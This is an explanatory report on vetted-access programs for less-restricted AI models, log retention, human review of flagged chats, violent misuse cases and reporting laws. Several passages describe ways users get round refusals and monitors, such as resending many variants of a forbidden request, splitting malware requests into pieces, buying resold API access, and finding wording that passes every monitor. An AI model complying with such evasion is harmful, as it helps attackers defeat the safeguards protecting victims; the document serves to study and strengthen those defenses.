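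Rescorla's objection is much weaker for the insiders in this comparison. A police officer who wants an ex-partner's address gains nothing from downloading a model, because the address is in a police database that the downloaded model cannot reach. The same is true of a clerk using a hospital's AI assistant or an analyst using a bank's. In those jobs the danger comes from the data and tools, which the organization controls, so limits on what each role's assistant can reach still work when anyone can download a capable model.

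## How do AI developers loosen refusals for vetted users, and what do they require in return?

OpenAI and Anthropic both give vetted security professionals models that refuse less, and Anthropic has begun to do the same for biologists. In return, users must prove who they are, describe their work, secure their accounts and, in most cases, let the developer keep a record of what they ask. The developer can cut off anyone who abuses the access, but that is usually a much milder penalty than dismissal or prosecution.

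### From one identity check to two tiers

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) points out that the request "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come before a repair or a break-in. Filters that blocked such requests had therefore hindered honest work. Under the program, individuals who verified their identity through an automated check met fewer refusals. Teams that wanted a more permissive model had to request an invitation.

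In April OpenAI added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its main model trained to refuse less. OpenAI needed a separate model because relaxing the filters would not have changed the main model's trained tendency to refuse.

The next version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, followed in May, and OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how the access levels differed. When asked for code to exploit a publicly known software flaw, the ordinary GPT-5.5 refused, while the same model with trusted access wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on. The trusted-access model refused a second request, for an attack on a live target, but GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote the attack and used it to break into a test service. The second request did not establish that the user owned the target, so the only protection against a dishonest user at that level was the vetting and any later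 monitoring.

OpenAI reorganized the program in August into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, days after delaying a model called Astra because of the hacking ability it showed in safety tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Blue is for defensive work such as analyzing malware or responding to a break-in. Red also covers authorized attacks, such as penetration testing, in which an organization has someone try to break into its systems to find weak points. Individuals can apply only for Blue.

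The two tiers differ greatly. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives the share of advanced requests, such as getting around a login or combining several exploits, that each model completed in an internal test.

| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
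| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue made almost no difference to these requests. The test is weak evidence about everyday defensive work, where Blue may help more because it removes filters that sometimes block legitimate requests.

Blue also covers less as models improve. According to OpenAI, Blue customers get the same refusals as everybody else on GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and only Red customers who switch Daybreak on get fewer. An independent researcher therefore has to choose between the newest model and an older one that refuses less. Access to the strongest specialist model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires another approval on top of Red.

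### Anthropic's programs for security and biology

Anthropic at first withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to about 50 organizations, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Google, to test their defenses, and in June it opened the program to 150 more, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). At the time, Anthropic thought no developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing*.

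It has since released the public Fable models alongside Mythos, the less restricted version, which only vetted customers can use. Security teams get Mythos, along with less filtered versions of Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models, through the Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers:

- **Defense Access** covers work such as incident response and checking whether a flaw is real. Individuals can apply, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days.
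- **Red Team Access** covers penetration testing and writing exploits, for up to 75 people in an organization. The target is two weeks, but heavy demand has made reviews slower.
- **Specialized Access** covers authorized attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, for up to 25 people. Anthropic reviews each applicant together with the US government and sets no target.

Applicants for the upper tiers must attest that they run background checks on their staff. A company's own red team, the employees who attack its systems to test them, must also confirm that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. The AI developer cannot grant that permission itself. Anthropic takes the customer's word that the approval is given, whereas an FBI attorney reads the facts behind each search.

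No tier permits extortion, election interference, physical damage or the mass destruction of data. Approval can also be limited to the uses that the customer described, as in Anthropic's September email *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026).

Developers can also turn applicants down for reasons other than identity and purpose. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* explains that the company is more cautious with organizations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or the police, and considers whether a government could force an applicant to hand over its access. Governments can also control access directly. US export controls made Mythos 5 unavailable for a time, and Anthropic first restored it to a set of US organizations with the government's approval.

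Anthropic's newer program for biology, the Life Sciences Verification Program, is meant for researchers whose questions Fable still passes to a weaker model. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the company developed the program with the US government, and it gives approved researchers access to Mythos with filters suited to their work and all its other safeguards in place. The first participants had joined by the end of August. Security customers in the Cyber Verification Program get no extra freedom in biology, because that program changes only the cybersecurity filters.

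| | OpenAI's Daybreak | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who qualifies** | Blue: adults with a paid plan, an identity check and a hardware security key, and organizations. Red: organizations only | Defense: individuals and organizations. Upper tiers: organizations with evidence of their testing work | Vetted life scientists, at first only in US organizations |
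| **What it unlocks** | Blue: fewer refusals on some general models. Red: fewer on the newest ones, plus specialist models | Mythos, and fewer refusals on Opus and Sonnet, by tier | Mythos for professional research and development |
| **What the developer logs** | Requests and answers, for up to 30 days by default | Requests and answers, for at least 30 days on Mythos, with some exemptions | Requests and answers, for 30 days by default |
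| **What can end access** | Cyber abuse, work outside the approved scope, resale, or missing the login requirements | Activity that breaks Anthropic's policies, or serving customers without approval | Breaking Anthropic's general usage policy |

### Why the developers want logs

Some attacks are visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that one way to get past a filter is to send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request until one works. Each failure may look like noise by itself. Under zero data retention, a developer cannot connect these requests and has little evidence to prove misuse afterwards.

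OpenAI warned in April that its more permissive models might come with limits on zero data retention, especially for customers who reach them through another company's platform, where OpenAI knows less about the user and the purpose. Daybreak approval still doesn't include zero data retention. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days when customers connect their own software to its models, and customers need separate approval to be excluded.

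Anthropic went further in June 2026 and began keeping requests and answers on Mythos and Fable for 30 days, even for business customers who had zero data retention on its other models. Its staff cannot read them by default. A small group of approved reviewers can do so through a controlled process, for instance after an automated system flags a conversation, and Anthropic records each access in a log that the reviewers cannot alter. The reviewers are authorized users too, and Anthropic controls them much as a hospital controls its staff.

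Many banks and hospitals have promised not to leave such data with a supplier, so both companies are building systems that look for misuse while the customer keeps the data. In OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, software checks related exchanges for patterns of misuse, and OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). The customer sees the full alert and can share the underlying exchange to appeal. Customers must set this up before using GPT-6 Cyber with zero data retention. Anthropic's version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, also leaves any human review to the customer by default.

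This arrangement is well suited to dealing with misuse by an employee, because the employer has the evidence and can dismiss the employee. In the tax leak, different parties had the evidence and the power to dismiss. The arrangement is much weaker if the customer itself misuses the model.

Anthropic's exemptions from data retention are hard to reconcile with its reasons for keeping logs. Its earlier application form, *Cyber Use Case*, excluded organizations with zero data retention. Now members that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos can keep it, at least until the new system is ready. They are also the only customers who can join on Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for offering other companies' models, because the program normally requires that people be able to review automated flags and Bedrock doesn't support that yet. Real-time filters still apply to these customers.

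Thirty days is also short compared with the delays in earlier cases. Flock's audit tool flagged the Kentucky officer's searches more than three months after they ended, and investigators first visited the IRS contractor 35 months after his first theft. A company that discovered a break-in after two months could ask the AI developer to identify the user who planned it, but the developer would have deleted the record unless an automated system had flagged it or the law required the developer to keep it.

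### What can a developer do to somebody who cheats?

An ordinary customer who abuses a model risks little, because the developer can close the account but the customer may be able to open another with a new email address. Somebody who has shown Anthropic a passport and taken a live selfie cannot return so easily, and investigators would know whom to look for. In Becker's terms, vetting raises both the chance of being caught and the penalty. The developer accepts less prevention up front because it expects the possible consequences to deter more misuse.

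Individuals in Daybreak must log in with a physical security key, a small device that proves the person logging in has it with them. The key is mainly meant to keep thieves out, but it also makes it harder for members to lend their accounts or blame misuse on a stolen password. A password alone could not prevent the alleged use of a colleague's login in the Indianapolis police case.

Loss of access is the quickest sanction. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion, whereas the average IRS snooping case took 464 days. But losing access may be a weak deterrent. Suppose reduced refusals save an independent tester $10,000 a year, and the tester can replace most of that within a few weeks by joining a rival's program or using a downloadable model. A ban then costs the tester about $1,000, compared with the $300,000 that dismissal cost the employee in the earlier example.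 If a criminal offers $5,000 for one attack, the threat of a ban would not deter the tester even if detection were certain.

Losing access would be far more serious for a testing firm with 75 approved users and clients waiting for results. The firm would have good reason to supervise its staff, and unlike the developer, it could dismiss the person responsible. The sanction therefore works best on organizations, which can in turn discipline their employees.

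The developer could also sue, since members agree to its terms and attest to their security measures, but I doubt this adds much deterrence. The developer's own loss from a break-in at another company would be small and hard to prove, and the victim has no contract with the user. A lawsuit by the victim would run into Shavell's problem of a culprit who cannot pay.

Prosecution is a much heavier threat, and AI misuse may be easier to prosecute than police snooping. The Georgia sergeant escaped the federal hacking law because he had a valid login to the database. A penetration tester who attacks a stranger's server has no permission to access it, so the usual hacking laws apply, and the developer may be able to give investigators a name and a record of the requests. But the developer can only refer the case to prosecutors, who may decline it and can do little about a user in a country that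 won't cooperate.

### Who has joined, and who is reselling access

Neither company seems to have published how many users its current program has admitted, rejected or removed. In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced a plan to expand to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Anthropic's figures for Glasswing add up to about 200 organizations.

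These programs are large enough that some misuse is likely. Minnesota documented misuse by 0.8% of its police users in a year. At that rate, about 40 members of a 5,000-person program would misuse their access each year. Security professionals who have applied and passed an identity check may well do so less often, but one who did could cause far more damage than an officer who looks up an ex-partner.

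The best public warning about access reaching the wrong people concerns resale. On November 24, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in attacks that use AI. It attributed their lower cost largely to ready-made hacking software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. An API lets other software use a model, and a reseller sells that access to people without their own accounts.

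Resale defeats the arrangement because the log identifies the reseller but not the person making the request. If the developer bans the reseller, buyers can switch to another. The NCSC did not link the resold access to vetted accounts, and ordinary accounts seem a likelier source because they are easier to get. Anthropic describes rivals who use thousands of fake accounts to copy its models' abilities, so people can evidently get accounts in bulk.

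Both companies forbid members to share their access, and they back the ban with technical limits. GPT-6 Cyber accepts requests only from network addresses that the customer has listed in advance. Anthropic requires Defense Access customers to replace their API keys, the codes that let a program use their account, at least every seven days, so anyone who bought a key would get little use from it. From December 15, it will stop accepting API keys from these customers altogether. But a member could still enter requests for outsiders, and they would be logged as the member's own.

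A complete ban would also exclude security companies that work for clients. Anthropic approves some of them separately, on the condition that their own staff operate the model and the client receives only finished work, such as a report. OpenAI has a separate partner program for security services that outside customers use.

### Does vetting shut out independent researchers?

Many of the first members were very large companies. Eight of the 17 organizations named in OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) are big banks or investment firms, including JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs. Helton (2026) complained in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* that Mythos was going only to those "hand-selected by Anthropic". Helton had triggered the new filters by asking Claude to look for interesting patterns in the settings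 of a common programming tool.

The rules have become clearer since then, but they still favor organizations. A small testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with a recent public credit for finding a flaw or with a recognized accreditation. Without either, it needs a year of business registration, recent evidence of client work and at least two certified testers, so a person working alone would not qualify. Individuals cannot apply for the upper tiers at either company.

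In April, OpenAI responded to this worry by rejecting the idea that anyone should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It promised objective criteria such as identity checks. It wants to automate these checks because, if they cost almost nothing to run, they can be open to lone researchers as well as banks. OpenAI has also committed $10 million in credits, with early grants to smaller security firms such as Trail of Bits and Semgrep. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announces $35 million for groups that work on the security of open-source software.

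That is a good reply for defensive work, since anyone with a passport and a paid account can apply for the lower tiers. It is a poor reply for people who find flaws by attacking systems, because a basic identity check raised OpenAI's completion rate on advanced requests only from 1.5% to 2.0%. The developers do have a reason other than favoritism, which is that a lone researcher has no employer who could supervise or dismiss them. A ban is therefore often the only sanction the developer can impose by itself, and it may do the researcher little harm.

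Bug bounty programs, in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws, could help AI developers vet individual researchers. The platforms that run these programs often know who a researcher is, how reliable their past reports were, and which systems the owners have agreed to let outsiders test. If a platform vouched for all three, a developer could let the researcher use its specialist model on those systems only. A researcher who broke the rules would stand to lose bounty income as well as access to the model.

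## Can logs of AI use be reviewed well enough to deter misuse?

Log review can probably deter employees and other users whose names the reviewers know and who have something to lose. It does much less to deter people who can open a new account after a ban. Software already spots many suspicious chats, so the harder steps are getting a person to read the right ones, identifying who wrote them, and imposing a penalty that matters to that user.

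### From a stored chat to a penalty

A review of AI use has five steps:

1. Capture: the provider or the customer stores the requests and answers.
2. Automated scoring: software rates each exchange and flags the worst.
3. Human reading: a trained person decides whether a flagged exchange is really misuse.
4. Attribution: somebody connects the account to a person.
5. Action: the operator warns, bans or dismisses the user, or tells the police.

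OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a review process of this kind for violent threats in ChatGPT. The detection software includes classifiers, blocklists and hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. Staff read a flagged exchange and the conversation around it, then dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for deeper investigation. If investigators find an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI notifies the police. Banned users can appeal.

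The chance that misuse leads to a penalty is the product of the chances that each step succeeds, as in Nagin's chain from arrest to sentence. If each of the five steps worked 80% of the time, only about a third of misuse would end in a penalty.

### How many alerts can people read?

Suppose a service handles a million sessions, 10 of which are misuse. Its detector catches 90% of the misuse sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, so it produces 9 true alerts among about 1,009. If staff can read only 100 alerts and choose them at random, each misuse session has about a 9% chance of being found (0.9 × 100/1,009).

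Becker's condition for deterrence is that this chance times the penalty exceeds the gain from misuse. The table uses two penalties from earlier examples, a dismissal that costs an employee $300,000 and a ban that costs an independent security tester $1,000. It assumes for now that whoever reads the logs always recognizes misuse and that a penalty always follows.

| Change from the starting case | Chance of finding each misuse | Largest gain that dismissal deters | Largest gain that a ban deters |
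|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | $26,800 | $89 |
| Detector catches all 10 | 10% | $29,700 | $99 |
| False alarm rate of 1% | 0.9% | $2,700 | $9 |
| False alarm rate of 0.01% | 83% | $248,000 | $826 |
| Staff read 500 alerts | 45% | $134,000 | $446 |
| Better ranking puts 6 of the 9 true alerts in the 100 that staff read | 60% | $180,000 | $600 |
| Staff read every alert | 90% | $270,000 | $900 |

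A detector that misses nothing barely helps, because there are too few people to read the alerts. Reducing false alarms or ranking alerts better helps a great deal. But if a ban is the only penalty, even reading every alert deters only misuse worth less than $900 to the tester. An identity check that raised the tester's likely loss if caught to $20,000, perhaps by making prosecution possible, would deter misuse worth up to about $1,800 without adding readers.

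The real chance is lower than 9%. If readers recognize three-quarters of the misuse they see and the provider can identify the people behind half of the accounts, it falls to about 3%. But repeated misuse raises the chance of being found. At 9% per session, a user who misuses the system ten times has about a 61% chance of being found at least once, if the sessions are independent.

Large providers can read only a small fraction of their alerts. ChatGPT handles more than 2.5 billion queries a day, according to Mother Jones (2026). If software flagged 0.1% of them, that would be 2.5 million alerts a day, and spending two minutes on each would take more than 10,000 people. OpenAI has far fewer reviewers. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it has to read.

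Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a day, so software must make most decisions by itself. The total is a poor measure of dangerous misuse, because the company also bans people for breaking its commercial terms or its rules on supported regions, and one person may have lost many accounts.

Reviewing logs is much easier for an employer. A hospital or police force whose staff run 10,000 AI sessions a day would get about ten false alarms a day from the same detector, and one reviewer could read them all in a morning. Each misuse would have a 90% chance of reaching that reviewer, who works for the same organization, can ask the user's manager about it, and can start disciplinary proceedings.

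### How AI logs differ from database logs

A chat with an AI model may contain the user's actual purpose, whereas a police database log holds a name, a time and perhaps a typed reason, which is often false. In 2026 OpenAI reported a 25-year-old Florida man to the FBI after he described plans to rape and kill a former girlfriend, according to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), which draws on USA Today. A deputy who read his messages saw rehearsal and planning rather than vague venting. The police arrested him in May, and in August he pleaded guilty in exchange for eight years' probation.

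*챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026) reports that the man also told ChatGPT he had bought guns, and that his lawyer later denied that he had bought any. A log shows what a user typed, but a reviewer still has to find out whether it is true. That was harder in this case because the sheriff's office had received only the man's side of the conversation.

A careful user can also leave the purpose out of a prompt. A Mother Jones reporter asked ChatGPT how to keep a common type of rifle from jamming and got a seven-point list. When he later mentioned that he wanted to train for hitting many targets quickly, the chatbot gave him more tips and some encouragement. Most people who ask about jamming are presumably target shooters, so a reviewer would have little reason to flag his first question.

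Agents make the logs far longer. In the security test described earlier, Claude Opus 4.8 processed an average of about 247,000 tokens before it refused. That is very roughly 185,000 words, which would take a person more than 12 hours to read. A reviewer therefore has to rely on another model to pick out the important passages, and will miss any that it doesn't flag.

Users can also split a task so that no reviewer sees all of it. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea* describes Russian-speaking users who asked ChatGPT for malware, were refused, and then asked for the pieces one at a time. OpenAI could see all the pieces in that case, but it found in a later investigation that misuse is seldom confined to one platform and that one influence operator had used more than one company's model.

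Finally, harm can follow a chat within minutes. At Florida State University in April 2025, the accused gunman asked ChatGPT how to take the safety off a shotgun about three minutes before the shooting began, according to chat logs that a local television station obtained. Two people died and six were injured. No review team could have read an alert, identified him and warned the campus in that time. Reviewers would have had a better chance with his earlier chats, in which he wrote about suicide, asked what happens to school shooters in court, and asked when the student union was busiest.

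AI companies generally promise customers on business plans not to look at their chats except in unusual circumstances, and OpenAI has more than nine million users on such plans. A person in the industry described these plans to Mother Jones as "a total blind spot". A threat assessment specialist said that most of the half-dozen recent cases he had seen involving chatbots concerned possible workplace violence. Employers control the data and could fill this gap, but only if someone there reads the logs.

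### What the developers have caught

OpenAI and Anthropic publish reports on users they have banned. OpenAI's February 2026 report covers romance scammers, fake law firms and an influence campaign against Japan's first female prime minister, according to Carrier Management (2026). One banned user was linked to Chinese law enforcement, and their chats revealed a large, carefully planned covert campaign. Other users, probably in China, had asked for information about Americans and the locations of federal buildings.

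Anthropic's account of GTG-1002, the espionage campaign mentioned earlier, gives more detail about timing. The company noticed the activity in mid-September 2025 and spent about ten days investigating it and closing accounts. By then the attackers had targeted roughly 30 organizations and broken into a small number of them. This response was quick compared with the IRS's, but too slow to prevent those break-ins.

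These reports show that companies can catch skilled users, but not how many go unnoticed, because a company can only report the users it found. Cases that become known through violence have the opposite bias, since they include only the failures and a few near misses.

| Case | What the user typed | When OpenAI acted | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida State University, April 2025 | Suicidal thoughts, questions about school shooters, a question about the gun's safety | After the shooting | Two dead, six injured |
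| School in Finland, May 2025 | Hundreds of queries over nearly four months, on stabbing tactics and hiding evidence | No public sign of action | Three girls stabbed |
| Tumbler Ridge, Canada, February 2026 | Scenarios of gun violence | Banned the account eight months earlier, did not tell police | Eight dead, dozens injured |
| Florida, spring 2026 | Plans to kill a former girlfriend | Told the FBI before any attack | Harassment and threats, no attack |

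Even the successful case in the last row involved a delay. According to 박, the man wrote in March that he would kill the woman by the end of the month, but the sheriff's office did not receive his messages until May. Neither report makes clear whether OpenAI or the FBI caused most of the delay.

Reporting is routine for child sexual abuse material. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the American clearinghouse for such material in the first half of 2026. The company refers far fewer people to the police over violence, a little over 200 in the third quarter, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). US law requires the reports of abuse material but not the referrals over violence. An abuse image is also illegal in itself, and software can often match it to a known file, whereas a violent message may be written for a novel.

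### The account that OpenAI closed

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT user who had been describing scenarios of gun violence. About a dozen employees debated whether to alert the police, according to Fortune (2026). The company's leaders decided that the chats did not meet its threshold at the time, a "credible and imminent" risk, and the company banned the account.

On February 10, 2026, the user, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed two relatives at home and five children and an educator at a secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed herself. OpenAI contacted the Canadian police two days after the attack.

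The capture, scoring and human reading of her chats had all worked, but the last two steps failed. The company did not tell anyone who could visit her, and it did not notice that she had a second account until the police released her name, as O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, told the Canadian government. Joveski (2026) describes a later Mother Jones investigation, which alleges that in the months before the Tumbler Ridge shooting ChatGPT advised her on assembling 3D-printed weapon accessories and testing her gun's magazine. If some of those chats took place after June, ChatGPT was still helping her after the ban.

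A ban could not have deterred a user who was prepared to die. The log was useful only as a warning, and nobody outside OpenAI received it. A Canadian law enforcement source told Mother Jones that OpenAI seemed to be limiting its own risk by cutting ties with her and leaving her to use another chatbot.

It is harder to know whether a call to the police would have prevented the shooting. Officers already knew the shooter. They had gone to her home in 2023 after she started a fire, and had at one point taken guns from the house and later returned them, although she did not use those guns in the attack. She had also been treated in hospital involuntarily. Added to this history, a report of her chats about gun violence might have led someone to act, or it might have made no difference.

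The victims' families have filed seven lawsuits alleging that OpenAI was negligent in not reporting her and that ChatGPT was a defective product, according to Michigan Public (2026). If the lawsuits succeed, developers will have a financial reason to report more, much as banks report more when they fear fines.

### The reporting rules that followed

OpenAI loosened its own criteria first. Previously, a user might have had to name a target, a method and a time before the company treated a threat as imminent. O'Leary wrote that reviewers no longer need all three and that mental health and behavioral experts now help with difficult cases. She said the company would report the June 2025 account if it were discovered today, and promised a direct contact for the Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return.

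Canada's AI minister asked OpenAI to review earlier flagged cases under the new criteria, according to Engadget's *Canadian government says OpenAI will take further steps to strengthen safety protocols*, but it was unclear whether the company had agreed. That would be a sensible use of old logs, since people whose cases did not meet the old criteria may still be dangerous.

The roughly 200 referrals in the third quarter are hard to judge without an earlier figure for comparison or a count of how many led the police to a real threat. OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026). The company has also tightened limits on what ChatGPT tells teenagers about weapons, even when they show no sign of violent intent.

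The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34 in June. The bill, as published by the Parliament of Canada, would require a chatbot company to tell a new regulator what criteria, "if any", it uses for notifying the police and how many times it has notified them, but would not require it to report a dangerous user. If a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure somebody, the chatbot would have to break off the conversation immediately and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. The maximum fine would be 5% of worldwide revenue or $20 million, whichever is greater, according to Torys' *Bill C-34* (2026).

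British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, wanted a duty to report, but the federal minister told her that guidelines would cover it (Fraser Valley Today, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026). In September she asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). The Safe Social Media Act was still before a parliamentary committee in early December, and MediaPolicy.ca expects changes (*The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, 2026).

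In The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026), Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, calls reporting every suspicion "just not workable". For example, suppose that 80 of ChatGPT's 800 million users are planning an attack, and that a reporting rule catches 64 of them but also flags one harmless user in 10,000. The police would receive about 80,000 reports, of which about one in 1,250 would be genuine. They would have to sort these with less information than OpenAI's staff have, and some officers would visit and frighten harmless users, such as a teenager who writes horror stories.

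### Could monitoring stop a catastrophe when refusals fail?

When GPT-4 and Claude 2 were current, the AI safety group Redwood Research argued in *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* that developers could manage even catastrophic misuse without models that reliably refuse. It assumed that an amateur trying to build a biological weapon would probably need to ask for advice hundreds of times. The developer would therefore have hundreds of chances to catch the person and would need to succeed only once.

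Under the plan, the developer first restricts what the main model can do by removing dangerous biology from its training data. It offers a separate biology model, at perhaps five times the price, only to customers who have shown a document such as a passport. Several different monitoring models check each exchange, and experts read the most suspicious ones. If they catch someone seeking a weapon, the developer permanently revokes that person's access and reports them to the FBI. Anyone they catch trying to trick the model also loses access.

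Suppose experts read the most suspicious 0.1% of exchanges, and this has only a 5% chance of catching each request from a skilled attacker. The chance of catching the attacker within 100 requests is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%.

This is far better than the 9% in the earlier example because the attacker has to keep coming back and the experts read every alert. If they could read only a tenth of the alerts, the chance per request would be 0.5%, and the total would fall to about 39%. Even if they read every alert, an attacker who needed only ten requests would face a 40% chance of being caught. Redwood Research acknowledges that an attacker might need only a few good answers. It thinks so few probably wouldn't help much, but calls this a potential crux.

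The calculation also assumes that each request has an independent chance of being caught. An attacker who finds a wording that gets past every monitor may be able to use it 100 times. Redwood Research hopes that using several different monitors makes such a wording very hard to find, since the attacker can't practice without risking a ban. It proposes a test in which hired experts try to get about 50 varied weapons requests through the system without being caught.

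A 99.4% chance of stopping each attacker is also not enough if many people try. With 200 determined attackers, the chance that at least one gets through is about 70%. Redwood Research proposes shutting down the service or strengthening the monitoring once more than three FBI investigations are open. That would work if the attackers came one after another and the FBI moved quickly.

The plan depends on the passport check. Without it, an attacker could spread 100 requests over ten accounts, lose about four of the accounts and continue with the other six. An attacker could also take half of the questions to another company or to a downloadable model, and the plan covers neither.

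The school stabbing in Finland is a discouraging comparison. A monitor with a 5% chance of catching each query would almost certainly have caught a boy who made hundreds of them, so either the real chance was much lower or nobody acted on the alerts. However, he was an ordinary user of a general chatbot, not an identified customer of a closely watched biology service, and Redwood Research proposed much lighter review for general models. For cybercrime, it suggested that people read the most suspicious 0.01% of requests, reasoning that a developer can tolerate many small crimes but not one epidemic.

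This kind of monitoring doesn't depend on deterrence, so it can stop a person who doesn't fear prison if reviewers act before the last necessary request. An agent that could complete all 100 steps in an afternoon would leave them little time. Redwood Research suggests automatically pausing users who have several requests waiting for review, so an honest biologist would face a delay instead of a refusal.

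### Copying the banks

A banned user can move to another company that doesn't know about the ban. In *Balancing Safety and Privacy*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, de Mello Barreto (2025) therefore considers two American laws as models for AI companies.

US law requires online services to report the child sexual abuse material they find but doesn't require them to look for it. Courts have upheld the law partly for that reason. A company the government forced to search would be acting as its agent, and the Fourth Amendment limits government searches. But a company can avoid having to report anything by not looking, for example by encrypting its users' chats or running the model on their own devices.

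The Bank Secrecy Act also requires records. The Supreme Court upheld it in 1974, partly because the government still needed legal process to see the records. A similar rule would fix the first step of the review chain by making AI companies keep logs they might prefer not to have.

de Mello Barreto would limit such a rule to catastrophic dangers, such as biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure. Software would look only for set warning signs, companies could not send the government chats in bulk, and they would have to delete records after a fixed period unless a court ordered otherwise. These limits would also reduce the overreporting that banks' suspicious activity reports suffer from, since fewer kinds of conversation would count.

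The comparison with banks is weakest on privacy. A payment record shows that somebody paid a clinic, but a chat may reveal the diagnosis, an affair and the person's fear of telling their spouse. In 2018 the US Supreme Court gave mobile phone location records more protection than bank records because they reveal so much about a person's life. De Mello Barreto thinks courts might treat AI chats the same way and reject blanket monitoring. A narrow monitoring rule would have a better chance of being upheld, but nobody has tested one in court.

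### What the logs cost in privacy

The burden of log review falls mostly on innocent people. One former OpenAI reviewer felt as if she read people's diaries for a living, according to the Pulitzer Center. Michael German, a former FBI agent who now works on civil liberties, told Mother Jones that such monitoring "produces lots of false alarms", and that the police have often handled genuine reports badly. OpenAI does not refer people who threaten only themselves to the police, because it considers their privacy more important.

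Governments can also request stored chats. OpenAI reported that government requests for the content of users' chats rose from 75 in the second half of 2025 to 146 in the first half of 2026, while requests for other account data rose from 224 to 620. OpenAI (2025) requires a warrant or its equivalent before it hands over content, except in emergencies. This protects users, but deleting chats protects them more, because a provider can't hand over what it no longer has.

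Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* argues that vague duties and large fines will push companies to monitor users more closely and report more to the police. The bill lets companies choose their own reporting criteria, so this pressure would be indirect, but it is plausible because a company risks lawsuits if it misses a killer and complaints if it reports too much. People who expect to be reported may then stop confiding in a chatbot, including some who would have been persuaded to call a crisis line.

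Outsiders may have trouble checking how a company uses its logs. In September, British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents about its dealings with the Tumbler Ridge shooter, and the company asked a court to overturn the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026).

### Keeping less and reading less

A provider can reduce these costs by keeping most chats briefly and suspicious ones for longer. The two largest developers generally keep business customers' logs for about 30 days, if they keep them at all. ChatGPT receives 2.5 billion queries a day, so 30 days of logs would contain 75 billion queries. Keeping the most suspicious 0.1% for a full year would mean storing about 900 million queries, which would add only about 1% to that total.

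The longer period would have covered the eight months between the Tumbler Ridge ban and the shooting, but it would not help with misuse that the software failed to flag. If a victim complains after three months about a user whose chats looked harmless, the provider will already have deleted those chats. Bill C-34 would similarly require social media companies to preserve violent or terrorist posts for a year after removing them, but it has no matching rule for chatbots.

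Providers can also study how people use a model without reading individual conversations. Anthropic described a tool for this, Clio, in December 2024. A model notes the topic of each conversation, software groups similar conversations, and another model writes a short description of each group that leaves out personal details. Clio removes groups with too few users. For each remaining group, an analyst sees a count and a description such as "requests to write product reviews in bulk". Clio exposed a network of accounts that was producing spam for search engines, although no single conversation broke the rules.

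Reviewing logs in aggregate works well for finding coordinated misuse, which shows up as a pattern. It is a poor way to find one employee planning one attack, because the rule that hides small groups to protect privacy would hide that employee too. To catch rare cases, a model has to check each conversation and raise an alert, as the customer-run systems of OpenAI and Anthropic do. In those systems, people read a chat only if the software flags it.

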